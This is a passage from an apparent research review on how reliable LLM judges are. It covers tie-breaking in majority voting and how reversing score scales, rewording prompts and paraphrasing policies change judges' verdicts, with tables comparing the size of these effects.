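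A fairer baseline would break single-sample ties at random. If every tie were between the correct answer and one other, this would add half the tie rate to each result, giving 81.9% for one sample and 83.8% for eight. The gain from repetition would shrink from 9.8 points to about 2. This is an extreme case, because some ties probably involve three or four answers or leave out the correct one. The paper doesn't report the results needed to calculate the true figure, but tie-breaking could account for most of the gain. The same calculation halves the gain from the added sentence, from 3.0 points to 1.5, because the sentence also reduced the tie rate to 17.4%.

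Other details support this explanation. Adding just a second sample, which already allows half-point averages, raises accuracy to 77.3% and accounts for more than half of the total gain. GPT-5.4's scores for the same answer had an average standard deviation of only about 0.3 on the ten-point scale. Wang, Zhang and Choi likewise found that taking the mean of a judge's score probabilities helped almost entirely by breaking ties. That method needs only one request per answer.

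Breaking ties correctly is still useful to anyone who has to pick one answer. It would matter less in pairwise comparisons that force a choice, which may partly explain why voting added so little in *ReIFE*.

Lail and Markham kept extended reasoning off in all their runs. They suggest that reasoning may also reduce random variation and so replace some of the repeated samples, but they did not test this. On IF-RewardBench, majority voting still improved GLM-4.6's rankings with reasoning on, so reasoning does not always replace repeated sampling.

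## Tests of whether the judge responds to what the criteria say

Repeating a judgment can raise accuracy without making the judge follow its criteria any better, so some researchers test adherence more directly. They keep the answer being judged the same and change the prompt without changing what the criteria mean, such as by altering the wording or the numbering of the scores. If the verdict changes, something other than the criteria's meaning has influenced it. Researchers don't need trusted labels to run this test.

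Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when they get the same prompt twice, so a careful test subtracts the rate at which this happens. It also includes some prompt changes that should alter the verdict, because otherwise a judge that ignored the criteria could pass by never changing its verdict.

### Reversing the score scale

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers on a five-point rating scale but kept the descriptions, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor. Subtracting a reversed score from 6 converts it back to the standard scale.

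Suppose a judge gives a summary a 4 on the standard scale, meaning good but not excellent. If it follows the descriptions, it gives the same summary a 2 on the reversed scale, which converts to 6 − 2 = 4. If it tends to write "4" for decent work whatever the number means, it gives a 4 again, which converts to 6 − 4 = 2.

The researchers tested seven judges on summaries from SummEval, answers from BiGGen-Bench (where each task has its own rubric), and three sets used for comparing answers, including MT-Bench. The judges scored every answer separately and wrote out their reasoning first. They used a ten-point scale for MT-Bench and a five-point scale for the others.

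For six of the seven judges, the table shows how many percentage points less often the judge gave exactly the same score after the reversal than after receiving the standard prompt again.

| Base model | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.9 | 12.3 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.7 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.7 | 5.3 | 12.0 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
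| GPT-4o-mini | 24.9 | 24.2 | 27.2 | 16.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.2 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

Across all seven judges, the reversal reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and dataset, and by more than two points in 30 of them. The margins of error are much wider for the three proprietary models, so their smaller losses are uncertain.

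Subtracting the background rate changes the ranking of the judges. On SummEval, Gemma's converted scores matched its standard ones 80.8% of the time, and GPT-5.4's matched 81.9% of the time. With an unchanged prompt, Gemma repeated its score 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 86.2% of the time, so the conversion lowered agreement by 16.9 points for Gemma and 4.3 points for GPT-5.4. This correction favors erratic judges, because their scores already vary when the prompt stays the same, and a judge that scored at random would show no loss at all.

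The larger Qwen3.5-122B was no more faithful to the descriptions than Qwen3.5-27B, and it lost more agreement on four of the five datasets. This is weak evidence about size, though, because the 122-billion-parameter model uses only about 10 billion parameters at a time.

On SummEval, the reversal usually had the least effect on consistency, which the judge can check by comparing the summary with its source. It had more effect on coherence and relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that criteria are more robust when the judge can check them against something outside the answer. However, GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern on SummEval, and safety was among the most affected categories in BiGGen-Bench even though its criteria are fairly explicit.

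These results show that the numbers influence the scores, but they don't show how often ordinary scores are wrong. Scales on which 1 is best are unusual, and a judge may make mistakes with them that it wouldn't make with the standard scale.

### Averaging the two directions

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues score each answer on both scales, convert the reversed score to the standard scale and average the two. This raised accuracy over a single standard score in 17 of 21 combinations of judge and dataset. The average gain for the four open models was 1.9 points.

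Most of that gain seems to come from scoring twice. In a separate comparison on the same three datasets, mixing the directions beat two standard scores by an average of only 0.6 points, and two reversed scores by 0.2. Mixing was not clearly better than both alternatives in any of the 20 combinations tested.

Averaging also doesn't make a judge follow the descriptions. If a judge writes "5" on both scales, the converted scores are 5 and 1, and the average is 3 regardless of the answer's quality.

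### Predicting verdicts from the criterion alone

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) looked for influences on a judge's verdicts in the text of the criteria. Four models answered questions from HealthBench, and a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B decided whether the answers met criteria written by physicians. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict these verdicts from the text of each criterion, without the question or the answer.

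The classifier's balanced accuracy on held-out criteria ranged from 80.1% for Gemma's answers to 88.1% for MedLLaMA's. Always predicting the more common verdict would give a plain accuracy of 76% to 89%. The text also predicted verdicts better than chance on a smaller set of criteria for research reports.

This doesn't show that the judge ignored the answers, since some criteria are harder to meet than others. Suppose a perfect judge checks two kinds of criteria equally often. Answers meet 90% of the easy ones, such as advising the patient to see a doctor, and 10% of the hard ones, such as giving an exact dose. A classifier that recognizes the two kinds would predict the judge's verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 90%.

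HealthBench verdicts are easier to predict from the criteria's text because some criteria describe flaws, which most answers may not have. The words "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as unmet, as one would expect even from a perfect judge. A better test would have physicians judge the same answers. If the text predicted the model's verdicts much better than the physicians', the difficulty of the criteria alone couldn't explain the result.

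### Reversing the answer or the criterion

Bagaria and colleagues acknowledged the problem of difficulty and ran two further tests. In one, a model wrote one answer meant to satisfy a criterion and another meant to violate it. The judge gave the correct pair of verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 cases. It gave both answers the same verdict in 44.4% and got both wrong in 17.8%. It was therefore right on about 60% of the individual answers, compared with 50% for guessing. Difficulty can't explain this result, because the judge had the same criterion for both answers.

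The other test kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as expected for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of LLaMA's. In most of the remaining cases, the judge marked both the original criterion and its opposite as unmet. Both verdicts can be correct. If one criterion requires advice to see a doctor today and its opposite requires advice to wait at home, an answer that gives neither fails both.

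A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the altered answers and criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand. They didn't measure how often the judge changed its verdict when the prompt stayed the same. They also tested only one small judge, so the results provide little evidence about stronger ones.

### Rewording the instruction

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges with pairs of instructions that ask for the same decision in different words, such as whether a statement is "factually correct" and whether it is "accurate". Their Judge Sensitivity Score is the share of items on which a judge gives the same verdict with both wordings. They subtracted from this score the share of items on which the judge gave the same verdict when one wording was repeated.

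The table shows the average loss of agreement on the benchmark's 880 items, in percentage points. It leaves out results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time on a repeated prompt.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Loss from rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Accuracy of a statement | Yes or no | 5.7 |
| Better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 |

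Coherence has the largest loss, partly because its five-point scale offers more ways to disagree. Merging the scores into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) reduced the loss to 7.4 points. Model size didn't predict stability among Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

After allowing for similarities between models from the same developer, Bellibatlu and colleagues could show an average loss of more than two points only for coherence and factual accuracy. They checked the format of the paired instructions with a program, but no independent reader confirmed that the two instructions in each pair mean the same thing. The score measures stability, not accuracy.

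Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested five wordings of each prompt on five base models and found much larger effects. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among several sets of verdicts, was 0.89 when they repeated the same prompt and averaged 0.40 across wordings. Agreement was highest for whether the evidence supports an answer (0.69) and lowest for a yes/no verdict on the quality of a dialogue reply (0.26).

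Some of their rewordings went beyond synonyms and changed the judge's role or the description of the required output. People who compared the prompts rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in meaning.

Negation can also lead a judge to apply a rule backwards. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested judges on Korean customer-support dialogues, with each requirement stated either affirmatively or as a negation. Agreement fell more for negated rules in Korean than in English. In one case, the judge's explanation correctly identified the relevant behavior, but its verdict was wrong because it reversed the negated rule. Stating requirements affirmatively is an easy precaution.

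### Changes that should and should not matter

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested judges that read records of AI agents' actions and decided whether each agent had complied with a written safety policy. They reworded the policy by changing only its sentence structure, its vocabulary or the position of its exceptions, and three annotators confirmed that the meaning stayed the same. They also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks.

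For four small judges, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the background rate. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed 32% to 71%, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe". Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges respond to both kinds of change with comparable strength, but in these figures switching policies had at least three times the effect of rewording. The judges did use the policy, although its wording also influenced them. For a larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewording caused no changes beyond the background rate.

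### Single verdicts and average accuracy

Average accuracy can hide changes in individual verdicts. If a new wording corrects ten verdicts out of 100 and makes ten correct ones wrong, accuracy stays the same although a fifth of the verdicts have changed. On the disputed items in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's exam-question test, changing the prompt reversed 17.5% of verdicts but changed accuracy by only 2.1 points.

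Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, collected data on LLMBar that could measure this. Five open models judged all 419 pairs in both answer orders with three sets of criteria:

- The standard version asks for the better or correct answer.
- The strict version adds that an answer with any material factual or instruction-following error should lose.
- The evidence-first version tells the judge to check factual support and compliance before choosing.

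One instruction asks for an eight-character password, and the two answers have ten and eight characters. The eight-character password should win under all three versions. The strict version makes that clearer, so a judge that switches to the correct answer may be responding properly to the added text.

Ba and colleagues don't report how often single verdicts changed between these six conditions, or the accuracy in each. They used the data to estimate which majority verdicts are likely to be wrong. With the standard criteria and the original order, the majority was wrong on 37.1% of the test pairs. Among the half of pairs their method rated least risky, the error rate was 23.8%, compared with 26.5% for the best alternative. Each test used only 83 pairs, so this advantage is uncertain.

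The sensitivity measure estimates how much each condition usually shifts each judge and applies that shift to the pair in question, rather than directly counting changes on that pair. The result is largest when the judges are almost undecided, so it can miss a pair on which one wording has an unusual effect.

### Comparing strategy gains with wording effects

A study that tests each strategy with only one prompt can't separate the effect of the strategy from the effect of the prompt's wording. If rewording a prompt can change accuracy by two points, a two-point gain is weak evidence for the strategy. A standard significance test doesn't solve this problem, because it accounts for variation across test items but not across wordings.

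Most of the studies of wording measure agreement, which isn't directly comparable with accuracy. A judge can change an answer's score by a point and still rank the same answer first. In pairwise comparison, accuracy can change by at most the share of verdicts that change. For a typical judge in *JudgeSense*, rewording changed about 7% of the verdicts on which response was better, a figure that includes random variation. Accuracy could therefore have changed by up to about 7 points, but by much less if the new verdicts were right about as often as the old ones.

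In Kim and colleagues' results for the four open models on the three sets of answer comparisons, using two reversed scores instead of two standard ones changed accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, up or down. The largest change was 2.7 points, for Gemma on RewardBench. The table compares these effects with gains from the earlier experiments, all in percentage points of accuracy. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks and judges differ.

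| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reversing the score numbers, average size | 0.8 |
| Reversing the score numbers, largest effect | 2.7 |
| Adding criteria and a reference to the rules, *ReIFE* | 1.4 |
| PrePair, *ReIFE* | 1.7 |
| Self-generated criteria, five of the seven judges in *RubricBench* | 1.6 to 4.4 |
| RefEval with references by GPT-4o | 6.8 |
| Extended reasoning, Qwen 3 4B on RewardBench | 10.5 |
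| Human instead of self-generated criteria, *RubricBench* | 22.1 to 28.3 |

The average gains in *ReIFE* are no larger than the effect that renumbering can have on a single judge. They are somewhat stronger evidence than a gain of that size from one judge, because averaging over 25 base models partly cancels wording effects that differ between models. Any effect the models share would remain. In Kim and colleagues' data, reversing the numbers raised average RewardBench accuracy across the four models by 1.2 points. An effect of this size is much too small to explain the gains from human criteria and extended reasoning.

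Prompts for the same strategy can also differ in substance, as LLMBar's reference prompt and RefEval do. A weak result may therefore be due to a poor prompt rather than the strategy itself.

Testing each strategy with several wordings would make comparisons between strategies more precise. Suppose accuracy varies between equivalent wordings with a standard deviation of τ. If two strategies each use one wording, this variation adds a standard error of τ√2 to the difference between them, no matter how many pairs the judge sees. With k independently written wordings for each strategy, that standard error falls to τ√(2/k). If τ is 1 point, it is 1.4 points with one wording per strategy and 0.6 with five. Estimating τ itself takes more than a few wordings. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a design for measuring the effect of wording and finds that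 the estimate is still imprecise with three wordings.
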